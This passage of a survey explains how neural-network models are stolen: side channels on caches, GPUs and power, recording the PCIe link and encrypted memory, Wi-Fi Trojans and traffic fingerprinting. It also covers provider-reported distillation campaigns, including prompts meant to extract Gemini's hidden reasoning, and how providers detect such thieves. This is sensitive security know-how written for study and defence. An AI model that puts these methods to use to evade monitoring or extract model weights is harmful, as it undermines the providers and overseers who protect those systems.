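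The starting numbers depend heavily on which layers are counted. The 2018 version allowed 32 possible numbers of kernels and 11 kernel widths, or 352 options per convolutional layer. The published figure for VGG-16 appears to cover five different layers, since 352⁵ is about 5.4 × 10¹². The network has thirteen convolutional layers, many of them repeats. The 2018 version counted all thirteen, along with three layers of another type, and started from 4 × 10³⁵. It also assumed that the attacker already knew the number and types of layers.

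The number of candidate architectures left at the end matters more to a thief. The spy can't distinguish a pooling layer from a convolution that moves more than one pixel at a time. Two possibilities at each of the four boundaries between VGG-16's five blocks would give 2⁴ = 16 candidates, which is probably where the figure comes from. A thief could train all 16 and keep the best.

Intel's closed-source library, MKL, was harder to attack. It handles small matrices differently, and the attack on its 2018 version left 64 candidates for VGG-16 and 6,144 for ResNet-50. If each candidate took ten hours to train, training all 6,144 on one machine would take seven years.

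Yan and colleagues tested only these two networks, on a four-core workstation where the spy and the victim ran under the same operating system. Both networks are public designs, but the method calculates the layers instead of matching them against a list, so in principle it also works on unseen architectures. However, its assumptions favour common designs. The attacker rounds the number of kernels to the nearest multiple of 64, so a layer with 100 kernels would be recorded as having 128. The attacker also assumes that kernels are square, because a 2×4 kernel looks the same as a 1×8 one.

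### Library calls

Cache Telepathy works only if the multiplications run on the processor whose cache the spy shares, but many networks run on GPUs. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack called DeepRecon that avoids this limit. Even when a GPU does the arithmetic, the TensorFlow library calls functions on the main processor for each step of the network. The spy uses Flush+Reload to detect when the victim calls the functions for convolution, ReLU, two kinds of pooling and four other operations. It also watches a function that runs once per query, to tell where one run ends and the next begins.

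The attacker needs an ordinary user account and must share a copy of TensorFlow in memory with the victim's program. Hong and colleagues suggest that even a browser extension could do the spying. They tested 13 architectures and reconstructed two in full, a VGG network and ResNet-50, after watching a single run of each. The calls reveal the types of layers and their order but not their sizes, whereas Cache Telepathy reveals sizes but works less well on layers that don't multiply matrices. An attacker could combine the two methods if the victim's network runs on the main processor.

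### GPU profiles

In *InferNet* (2026), Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues used NVIDIA's profiling software, which helps developers find out why a program is slow. It lists the functions that a program ran on the GPU, how many times each was called and how long it took. They trained simple classifiers to recognise a network from these totals alone, without the order of the calls.

The candidate set contained 90 networks from 21 families, including language models. It had 66 different designs, 24 of which appeared in both PyTorch and TensorFlow. In the main test, on the 60 PyTorch networks, the best classifier identified every network correctly. Three numbers from each profile were enough for nearly perfect accuracy.

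This is closed-set identification, meaning the classifiers chose among networks they had been trained on, and the conditions were easy. Repeated runs of a network often produced identical profiles, and for most of the classifiers one training profile per network worked as well as twenty. To recognise a new architecture, the attacker first has to profile a copy of it. However, the best classifier still recognised known networks perfectly after the researchers replaced the final layer or removed half of the network's capacity.

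The classifier was less accurate when the attacker's GPU model or software library differed from the victim's. When it was trained on one of the two GPU models and tested on the other, the best results were 71.4 and 74.6 percent, although it identified the victim model's family correctly in about 96 percent of cases. When it was trained on PyTorch and tested on TensorFlow, or the reverse, the best results were 58.2 and 64.1 percent. Training on both libraries brought accuracy back to 100 percent.

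The attacker in InferNet runs the victim's model himself, so the attack isn't passive. He has an executable file that contains the model, perhaps from a product sold with a sealed model inside, and runs it under the profiler with an input of zeros. The experiments don't test whether he could profile runs that the X-ray company's customers start. He doesn't need administrator rights, but he does need access to the profiler, which newer NVIDIA software can reserve for administrators. Anwar and colleagues say that cloud platforms don't enforce this restriction uniformly.

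### Turn-taking, power and clock speed

A spy program can also compete with the victim's program for the GPU. When the two take turns, the GPU has to switch between their data, and the delay depends partly on what the victim's program was doing. According to Anwar and colleagues, Leaky DNN uses these delays to infer a network's layers and their settings during training. Training suits a passive attacker because it runs the same layers many times without any queries. A company that trains its model elsewhere and only serves it from the shared machine would not be exposed to this attack.

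DeepTheft targets a network's architecture using the energy meter in Intel processors, which Zhang and colleagues used to recover weights. According to a comparison in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, by Park, Kong and colleagues, the attack is not limited to a particular type of network. Other researchers showed that an ordinary program could recover encryption keys from the meter's readings, and *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Linux then restricted access to the readings. On an up-to-date system, the spy program would therefore usually need extra privileges to read the meter.

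Processors also raise and lower their clock speed as the workload changes. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Malan and others that used these changes to identify neural networks on edge devices, small computers that run a model near the source of the data. This kind of fingerprinting is closed-set identification, which matches a network to one in a known set.

GPUs also provide power and temperature readings. Fu and colleagues describe an attack, Energon, that collects them through NVIDIA's management software without administrator rights. It uses them to identify the family and some settings of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

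### Whether a spy program is passive

DeepRecon and the cache measurements in Cache Telepathy require no queries, so both are passive in the sense used here. Yan and colleagues expect the thief to query the service later, in a separate step, to train a surrogate with the recovered architecture.

The spy nevertheless changes how the victim runs. Each time the spy removes an instruction from the cache, the victim has to fetch it again from main memory. In one of the Prime+Probe recordings, the spy checked every 2,000 clock cycles. If each extra fetch takes 200 cycles, a plausible figure that is not from the paper, the victim could run up to about 10 percent slower while running a function the spy is watching. Its answers stay the same. This might count as an active attack on a strict reading of Standaert's definition, although the slowdown is a side effect of the measurement.

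A spy that competes for turns on a GPU interferes more with the victim program. If both programs always have work waiting and get equal turns, the victim takes about twice as long. Reading power and frequency values interferes least, because the processor updates them anyway.

### Interrupting an enclave at every instruction

A company that doesn't trust its cloud provider can run its model in the protected memory of an SGX enclave. At NDSS in 2026, Park and colleagues presented an attack in which a malicious operating system interrupts the enclave after roughly every instruction and measures how long that instruction took.

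A single measurement reveals little because most instructions take only a few cycles, but a long series is more useful because each function in the software has its own pattern of fast and slow instructions. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise these patterns and recover the order in which the functions ran, which gives the types of layers. A second statistical model follows the instructions within a function and counts how often its loops repeat. For example, the loop that adds a bias to each output of a layer runs once per output, so its count gives the number of outputs.

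The attack was trained on 300 randomly generated networks and tested on 100 others. On average it recovered 97.3 percent of each architecture for Darknet, 96.4 percent for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6 percent for ONNX Runtime, three libraries for running neural networks. It always found the right number of layers. It was less accurate on the window size of max-pooling layers, getting 71 percent right for Darknet and 58 percent for TensorFlow Lite.

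The test networks followed the same rules as the training networks, which combined ten types of layer in 24 basic arrangements. Two better-known networks, LeNet and a small VGG, didn't fit any of those arrangements. The attack identified every layer type in LeNet but got the settings of two layers wrong, and it got one activation function wrong in the VGG network. Adversarial examples prepared on the reconstructed LeNet fooled the original 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 34.0 percent for examples prepared on the best of four well-known architectures.

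This attack belongs in the bottom row of the grid of contact and inputs, with the attacks that disturb the machine, but its column is less clear. Park and colleagues averaged fifty traces for each network and let the attacker start the victim's runs, so the attack as published isn't passive. But the method uses only the size of the input image, not its contents. A malicious operating system could presumably interrupt the runs that hospitals start and average the traces from those instead, without sending any queries.

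| Attack | Possible architectures | Result | What the attacker needs | Test on unseen architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Over 5.4 × 10¹² for VGG-16 and 6 × 10⁴⁶ for ResNet-50 | 16 and 512 left | A program that shares the victim's cache | Two public designs, without a list of known networks |
| Hong and colleagues | 13 tested | Two reconstructed after one run each | An ordinary account and a shared copy of TensorFlow | The two reconstructed networks are public designs |
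| Anwar and colleagues | 90 networks | 100 percent on the same GPU model, at most 75 percent on another | An ordinary account, the profiler and the victim's executable file | Only modified versions of known networks |
| Park and colleagues | Combinations of ten layer types | 93.6 to 97.3 percent of the architecture | Control of the operating system and a copy of the victim's software | 100 random networks, LeNet and a small VGG |

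### Keeping programs apart

The simplest defence against Flush+Reload is to give each program its own copy of the library. This stops DeepRecon but not Cache Telepathy, which works about as well with Prime+Probe. Cloud servers can save memory by merging identical pages from different customers, which would make Flush+Reload possible between those customers, but Yan and colleagues say most providers have turned merging off.

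A provider can also divide the cache so that each program has its own part, which some Intel processors support. The victim then has less cache, so its matrix library has to use smaller blocks and it runs somewhat slower. Some newer Intel server processors also make these attacks harder, because pushing data out of the shared cache doesn't necessarily remove it from each core's private cache, as it did in older designs.

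Yan and colleagues also suggest shrinking the matrices by storing the network's numbers at lower precision. This saves memory but doesn't change the number of rows or columns, which the spy measures. It could still help if the library then used larger blocks, because the spy gets only a range for any dimension smaller than two blocks. Hong and colleagues changed the software framework to obscure the function calls, which significantly increased their attack's errors without changing the hardware or operating system.

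A company can avoid sharing a processor with other customers' programs by renting a whole server. Yan and colleagues call this an extreme solution because it wastes capacity. It also doesn't protect against the provider, who controls the operating system and could interrupt an enclave. Intel's AEX-Notify feature lets the enclave run some code after each interruption and makes it hard for an attacker to advance the enclave one instruction at a time. Park and colleagues expect it to hinder their attack, but it requires a recent processor and software support, and they list seven common tools for building enclaves that don't yet have it.

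Restricting access to counters takes fewer resources, but it has to cover every useful one. A limit on power readings doesn't by itself stop a spy from reading the clock speed, which varies with the same workload. Making the readings less precise may not be enough. Anwar and colleagues propose this defense against InferNet, but their results show that a classifier could identify about 55 percent of the networks from which entries appeared in the profile, without any times or counts. Hiding the function names would probably help more than rounding the times.

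GPU partitioning, such as NVIDIA's MIG, divides a processor's computing units and memory among customers. Programs in different MIG partitions don't compete for the same computing units, but they still share a power supply and a link to the main processor. Fu and colleagues describe two earlier attacks across MIG partitions. Behind Bars recognises models from delays in memory operations, and Veiled Pathways identifies a language model from the amount of traffic on the shared link.

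Fu and colleagues tested whether power readings leak information across partitions of an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. The victim ran a language model in one partition, while an ordinary account on the same machine read the power use of the whole GPU. The attacker wanted to infer the age of a person whose text the model had processed earlier, not to steal the model, which the attacker already knew. The model kept a numerical summary of that text, and the summary affected which of the model's experts ran on later requests and therefore how much power the GPU used. Using the power readings, the attacker could predict age better than a baseline that used only how common each age was in the training data.

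The attack wasn't passive, because the attacker had to make repeated requests in the victim's session, which the service allowed. But if power readings reveal something about a person's earlier text, they very likely reveal something about the model's architecture too, since different architectures require very different amounts of computation. Partitioning a GPU doesn't remove this leak if customers can still read the power use of the whole device. After the Energon attack, NVIDIA recommended turning these readings off on partitioned GPUs.

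## Reading buses, memory and network links

A spy program has to infer a model from timings because the operating system stops it from reading the victim's memory, but someone who can attach a recorder to the wires inside the computer may be able to read the model directly. A GPU can't use a model's weights until they reach its own memory, and in an ordinary computer they travel there unencrypted over the PCIe link from the main processor.

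### Rebuilding a model from the link to the GPU

Suppose the X-ray company also sells hospitals a computer with its model inside, for a yearly fee. *Hermes Attack* (USENIX Security, 2021) assumes a thief at one of these hospitals who wants to copy the model to avoid the fee. The company has protected the main processor and the disk, but the thief can put a protocol analyser, which copies everything sent over a link, between the motherboard and the GPU.

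The recording needs processing before it yields a model, because the packets often arrive out of order and only 1 or 2 percent of them matter. A small network that recognizes handwritten digits produced more than a million packets on one card, and about 20,000 of them were useful. The researchers restored the order by matching each reply to its request. They then looked for commands that move data into the GPU's memory or start a program on the GPU.

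NVIDIA doesn't document these commands, so the researchers first profiled their own machines. They ran known networks alongside NVIDIA's profiling software and recorded which GPU program belongs to which type of layer, and where each command holds settings such as the kernel size. The thief can then look up a start command from the victim's traffic in this database to find the layer's type. The command also contains the memory addresses that the layer reads from and writes to. If one layer writes to an address and another reads from it, the two are connected, so the thief can also find shortcuts. One of the addresses leads back to the command that delivered the layer's weights, and the thief copies them from there.

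For very large blocks of weights, the command doesn't give the length. The researchers calculated it from the architecture they had already recovered:

number of weights = a · b · D · n

where a and b are the kernel's width and height, D is the number of channels coming in and n is the number of kernels. A layer of 128 kernels measuring 3×3, with 64 incoming channels, has 73,728 weights. At four bytes each, the thief needs the next 294,912 bytes.

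The researchers rebuilt three networks on each of three NVIDIA cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti.

| Victim | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of original and copies | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit reader | 8 | 544,522 | 98.25 percent | 5 to 11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 60 | 15,001,418 | 93.59 percent | 11 to 17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 72 | 274,442 | 91.45 percent | 6 to 10 minutes |

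The copies lacked the originals' dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training and do nothing afterwards.

Power and radiation reveal a weight only while the chip multiplies it by an input, but the link carries the weight alone, as exact bits. The attacker has no noise to average out and no candidates to test, so one recording is enough, where the statistical attacks needed a hundred thousand or more. The researchers did run the victim on one image to make it load, but any image would have worked.

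A passive thief could record a run that the hospital starts, if he is recording when the model loads. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that a language-model service copies its weights to the GPU once, at startup, and keeps them there. A thief who started recording later would miss the weights until the next restart.

The recorder also needs enough memory, and the one in the experiments held 4 gigabytes in each direction. A larger VGG16 with about 500 megabytes of weights would have slightly exceeded that, because the link carries much more than the weights. *Hermes Attack* names an analyser with 64 gigabytes and suggests recording a big model in parts, over several loads. The researchers tested neither option. An 8-billion-weight language model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, before any overhead.

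### What encrypting the link changes

The Hermes paper noted that ordinary GPUs at the time couldn't encrypt this traffic. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs can, in a mode called confidential computing. According to Jain and colleagues, this mode encrypts data and information about GPU programs on the link to the main processor. It also encrypts NVLink, the connection between GPUs, within one protected group. A Hermes-style recorder would then collect ciphertext instead of readable weights and commands.

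Encryption doesn't normally hide how much data crosses a link, or when. If 16 gigabytes cross at startup, the model probably has about 8 billion 16-bit weights, which narrows down which public model it could be. The GPU still has to compute with the decrypted numbers, so encrypting the link doesn't stop an attacker from measuring the GPU with an antenna or a probe.

Coverage is also limited. NVIDIA's protection can cover up to a full rack of GPUs, but Jain and colleagues say that it doesn't extend to the network between racks, and that a distributed service with one unprotected machine is no longer protected end to end. They say the protection adds 10 to 20 percent delay and that most services run without it, but they don't give a count.

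Confidential computing controls which programs may read the weights in the GPU's memory but leaves them unencrypted there, because the GPU reads them on every pass and decryption would slow it down. Jain and colleagues warn that someone who probes the hardware directly could still recover the weights.

That would be difficult on most large data-centre GPUs. Their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits inside the same package as the processor, connected to it by thousands of microscopic wires. An attacker would have to open the package and attach a recorder to those wires without breaking the chip. Other cards have their memory chips soldered to the circuit board around the processor, so the wires are at least outside the package. The L40S cards used in the CloakLM experiments have this design, although the paper describes their memory as HBM.

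### Recording encrypted main memory

The weights usually pass through the computer's main memory on their way to the GPU, and that memory is much easier to reach. It comes on modules that plug into slots, and an attacker can insert a small circuit board called an interposer between a module and its slot.

Server processors can encrypt main memory for a trusted execution environment, a protected area such as an SGX enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way. In 2025, researchers published three interposer attacks on such systems. Intel (2025) says WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its older servers with DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail, which followed within weeks, was the first to work on the newer DDR5.

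Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe an interposer that hobbyists can build for under 1,000 dollars with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about 170,000 dollars. The interposer records only ciphertext, but the encryption is deterministic. In simplified form, data P at memory address a becomes

C = E(K, a, P)

where K is a key that stays the same while the machine runs. The same data at the same address therefore always gives the same ciphertext, and an attacker can recognise it without knowing K.

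The researchers used this against digital signatures. For each signature, the signing program draws a new secret random number and prepares a small table of values. It then works through the number a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose a table entry. The researchers built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts and used it to identify each entry the program chose. If the program handles four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit random number. An attacker who knows that number can calculate the signing key from the signature and the signed message.

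This method doesn't suit weights. The cipher encrypts 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold eight 16-bit weights, so a complete dictionary would need 2¹²⁸ entries. Intel describes the technique as being for low-entropy data, which has few likely values.

TEE.fail recorded memory traffic passively, but the rest of the attack required control of the machine. The interposer could record only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least sixteen for these protections, so Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to place the target data on that channel. They also emptied the processor's caches to force the data out to memory, and controlled the enclave's progress to keep it synchronized with their recorder. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

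WireTap used the same kind of read-only interposer. Battering RAM's interposer is itself active, because it redirects memory accesses to addresses the attacker controls.

Chuang and colleagues report stealing keys but not model weights, though one of the keys could help a thief obtain weights. A protected machine proves itself to a customer by attestation, a signed statement about its hardware and software. Using Intel's signing key from one machine, the researchers could forge such statements. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which let them pass the check for GPU confidential computing while running a language-model application without protection. A company that sends its model only to machines that pass this check could be tricked into sending it to the thief. The thief would get the model by deceiving the company rather than by watching the model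 run, and the researchers didn't try this on a secret model.

Intel and AMD don't plan to stop these attacks, and both consider physical attacks outside the scope of their protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

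### Hiding the layout instead of the weights

CloakLM is a software defence for services that run without confidential computing. Jain and colleagues assume that the computer running the model can be trusted, including its operating system and GPU drivers. The attacker is outside that computer, using a recorder on the PCIe link, a neighbouring computer or another customer's GPU. The attacker can get the raw bytes of the weights, but not the software's record of which bytes belong to which layer.

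Normally the attacker can work that out, because the software stores each layer in one continuous block of memory and loads the layers in order. CloakLM loads them in random order and scatters each one across the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pages. It also fills the link with dummy traffic. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it reduced the share of memory laid out continuously from 91.41 to 2.38 percent. The weights stay unencrypted, and the stated aim is to make theft more expensive, not impossible.

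In one test, the attacker had a copy of the GPU's memory, knew the architecture and had one correct answer from the model to check the reconstruction against. The attacker could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without the defence, but couldn't reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time with it. Those 64 megabytes are split into 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

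An attacker might not have to try every arrangement of the pages. If the victim is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the attacker could probably sort its pages by comparing them with the public model's, because each page holds about a million 16-bit weights and fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. The paper doesn't test this.

The evidence that CloakLM stops Hermes is weaker. Jain and colleagues had no hardware recorder, so they logged the transfers in software and generated the traffic that a recorder would have captured. They tested only one small network, which sorts inputs into two classes. After CloakLM shuffled the layers, the stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90 percent to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

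Jain and colleagues say that Hermes relies on layers arriving in order. As published, however, Hermes finds each layer's weights by following the addresses in the commands that start GPU programs, which should work whatever order the layers arrive in. They answer that modern services record the sequence of programs once and have the GPU replay it, so these commands no longer reveal the order. But the recorded sequence presumably has to cross the link at some point, and an attacker who captured it there might be able to undo the shuffling of the layers.

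Once the service is running, the defence causes no measurable delay in the model's answers. The dummy traffic adds 9.1 seconds to startup for a model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. Scattering the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. An operator can repeat the scattering to frustrate an attacker who keeps watching, and performance stays stable if the operator does so no more than about once every 1,000 to 1,500 passes through the model.

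### A radio leak planted in the device

The thief could also make the victim's device transmit its weights. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the chip's designer or manufacturer adds a hardware Trojan that reads the weights from memory and hides them in the device's ordinary Wi-Fi signal. The thief then needs only a modified receiver within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors. He sends nothing to the device and doesn't need the model's inputs, but the attack as a whole isn't passive, because someone has to tamper with the chip before the victim buys it.

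Every Wi-Fi frame begins with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver lock on to the signal. The pattern uses twelve frequencies, and the Trojan changes the strength of eight of them, one for each bit of a stolen byte:

A′ = (1 − α) · A if the bit is 1

A′ = A if the bit is 0

The intended receiver made no more errors than usual with α at 15 percent, but it made more at 20 percent, which could reveal the Trojan.

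One byte per frame is slow. Barbaza and colleagues calculate a rate of 3,105 bytes per second, at which MobileNetV3-Large, with 21.9 megabytes of weights, would take just under two hours. A language model with a billion 16-bit weights would take about seven and a half days.

These times assume that the device transmits full-sized frames almost without pause. To leak MobileNetV3-Large, it would have to send 21.9 million frames of 1,500 bytes each, or about 33 gigabytes of its own data. A camera that streams video could do that in normal use, but a sensor that sends one frame per second would need more than eight months.

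Reception errors matter as well. On a mediocre connection the thief got about 7 in every 10,000 bits wrong, while MobileNetV3-Large began to lose accuracy at less than one wrong bit in ten million. The Trojan repeats the weights in a loop, so the thief can record several copies and take the majority value for each bit. If errors are independent and each bit is wrong with probability p, a majority of three copies is wrong with probability

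3p² − 2p³

or about 1.5 in a million here. Nine copies were enough for every model the researchers tested, which would take about 18 hours for MobileNetV3-Large.

The prototype contained the radio but no AI processor, and the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They showed that the hidden signal works, but they did not demonstrate the full path from an AI chip's memory to the antenna. The thief must also already know the model's architecture, since the Trojan sends only the weights.

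### Scheduling messages in a mobile network

An observer who is further away and has no planted circuit can see only the pattern of a device's communication. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) applies this kind of observation to federated learning, in which several devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, and each device trains it on its own data and sends back an update.

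5G encrypts the updates but not the base station's scheduling messages, which specify when each device may send or receive data and how much. An observer with a radio receiver therefore sees a burst of downloading, a quiet period while the device trains, and a burst of uploading. A model with θ weights of 32 bits each produces an update of about 4θ bytes, and the length of the quiet period depends on how much computation the model needs.

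FLINT sorts these recordings into three families: convolutional networks, recurrent networks (which process a sequence step by step) and transformers. This is closed-set identification of the broadest kind, and it doesn't recover the number or sizes of the layers. On a test network with three devices and recordings of five minutes, the average F1 score was 0.930. F1 combines precision P, the share of the attack's guesses for a family that are right, with recall R, the share of that family's recordings that it finds:

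F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recurrent networks were the easiest to classify, at 0.978, and convolutional networks the hardest, at 0.895. Accuracy on a new victim may be lower, because Shuvo and colleagues split the recordings at random into training and test sets and don't mention keeping recordings of the same training session together. The classifier may therefore have trained on other parts of the sessions it was tested on.

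The classifier also can't distinguish recordings of the three families from other recordings. It was set to reject recordings on which it wasn't confident, but a threshold that kept about 90 percent of those from the three families also kept 88.9 percent of those it should have rejected, such as ordinary phone traffic. An observer who doesn't already know that a device is doing federated learning would therefore have no good reason to believe the classifier's confident answer.

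FLINT is passive towards the model but not entirely passive towards the network. The attacker first tries to connect to the base station with an unregistered SIM card. The attempt fails, but the base station's reply contains the settings needed to decode the scheduling messages. After that, the attacker only listens.

Shuvo and colleagues tested a defence that compressed the updates where possible and padded them to a fixed size, which increased traffic by 14 to 89 percent. The attack still correctly identified 79.8 percent of the protected recordings. Padding hides the size of an update, but the time between updates still depends on the model.

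## How visible each kind of attack is

A recorder on a bus or an antenna in a corridor adds nothing to the logs of the service it spies on, but the active thief at the X-ray company adds an entry with every image she sends. Each entry contains the time, the image, the answer, her account and her network address, and the account is usually linked to a payment. Companies that sell access to language models have searched such records for thieves, and in 2025 and 2026 they shared some of their findings with lawmakers and the public.

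### Thefts that providers have reported

These companies call training one model on another's answers "distillation". Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, which is legitimate. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is query-based extraction.

OpenAI began to raise concerns privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a memo to a committee of the US Congress in February 2026, OpenAI described "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences. The News quotes OpenAI's claim that accounts tied to DeepSeek employees reached its models through third-party routers that masked their source. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* also discusses networks of unauthorised resellers.

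Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as the memo, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only as a summary. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It doesn't say how many prompts Gemini had answered by then, or how many accounts had sent them.

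Eleven days later, Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, gave more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The three campaigns were visible in different ways. DeepSeek's accounts sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to individual researchers. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign,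 MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

By September the reported numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times as many as the February account attributed to DeepSeek in total. DeepSeek may have collected far more than before, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising its traffic.

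Large totals don't necessarily make any single account look unusual. The table shows Anthropic's counts per account per day. The 45-day figures for Alibaba come from an earlier letter to US lawmakers, which Lawfare describes.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, passing on its customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |
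| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Alibaba, in the letter | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | About 26 |
| Zhipu, collecting Claude's reasoning | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |

An office worker could easily send 26 messages a day. A programmer's automated assistant can make hundreds of requests in an afternoon, so even Zhipu's accounts might not have stood out by volume.

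The two counts for Alibaba also show how hard it is to know how much a thief has taken at any given moment. The letter covers 22 April to 5 June. If its count of 28.8 million exchanges was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, or more than two million a day. That is possible, given the peak of nearly three million a day. If the first count was incomplete, it left out a large part of the campaign. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but says Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

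If the accusations are right, a thief can get what he needs from a visible attack before anyone bans his accounts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*) that the first three campaigns had run for weeks to months. He called the gains "substantial", although Anthropic couldn't measure them precisely. Anthropic also says its own experiments produced a significant improvement with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

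All these figures are the providers' own claims, published without the logs an outsider would need to check them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and uses the February findings to argue for export controls on chips. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) makes a similar point about Google, whose threat reports present it as both victim and hero.

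The NSA, CISA and FBI have since made the same general accusation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and describes billions of tokens taken from several US providers. Its details need some care, because it dates DeepSeek's use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

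### How providers look for thieves

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, looks for signs of theft in an account's queries. For each new query, it finds the most similar earlier query that received the same label and records the distance between the two, which for images measures how much the pixels differ. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve, but many attacks of the time generated new queries by changing old ones in small, regular steps, so their distances bunched together.

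PRADA measures how closely the distances fit a bell curve with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ aᵢ · d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the average distance, and the aᵢ are fixed constants that bring W close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a limit the provider sets.

Suppose a hospital's images give distances of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13. For five values the constants are −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665, so W is about 0.999. A thief who alters one image four times in equal steps, then starts on a new one, might produce distances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, for which W is about 0.55. A real test needs many more than five queries, but the calculation is the same.

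An honest customer can fail this test. A traffic camera sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, with a sudden change whenever a lorry fills the view, so the distances between its queries may look much like the thief's. A thief can also pass the test by sending ordinary photographs, because it measures how queries relate to each other and can't detect what the customer does with the answers.

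Spreading the queries across accounts causes a more basic problem, because each account can stay below the number of queries the test needs. If the test needs 100 queries from an account, a thief with 20,000 accounts can send 1.98 million before any account reaches that number. Anthropic describes one proxy network, a service that resells access through its own accounts, that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network also mixed the thieves' requests with those of unrelated customers.

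The natural queries can even come from real users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests on to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved some of the exchanges for training. Because the customers wrote these requests for their own work, a test for artificial queries would have had no basis for rejecting them.

Providers therefore also look for links between accounts. Anthropic describes tools that detect coordinated activity, and classifiers that recognise attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. In one of its examples, a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless on its own, but less so when tens of thousands of variations arrive through hundreds of accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with as much traffic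 as a large company would generate.

Attackers can respond by dividing their work between providers, cloud platforms and resellers, so that no single company sees the whole pattern. Some resellers also remove the data that would identify the original user. The agencies recommend that companies compare their records, which could reveal a pattern too faint for any of them to detect alone. Zhao and colleagues also point out that comprehensive defences take resources at scale and that protecting the model can reduce the quality of the service. Neither Anthropic nor Google publishes how often its detection methods flag honest customers, so outsiders can't judge how strict the methods are.

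Even good monitoring may miss a thief who buys the answers from someone else. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. Like the third thief in the X-ray example, SenseTime was copying a model from other people's questions, so the provider's logs of those conversations contain only requests from people who wanted an answer. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found out, but SenseTime had also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, which may have exposed the company.

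### What queries reveal about architecture

Queries can also reveal something about how a language model is built. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) present an attack called NightVision in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. It estimates a model's number of layers, total number of weights and hidden dimension, which is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

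The method for the hidden dimension uses the last step of the model. If h is the final list of d numbers, the model multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W · h

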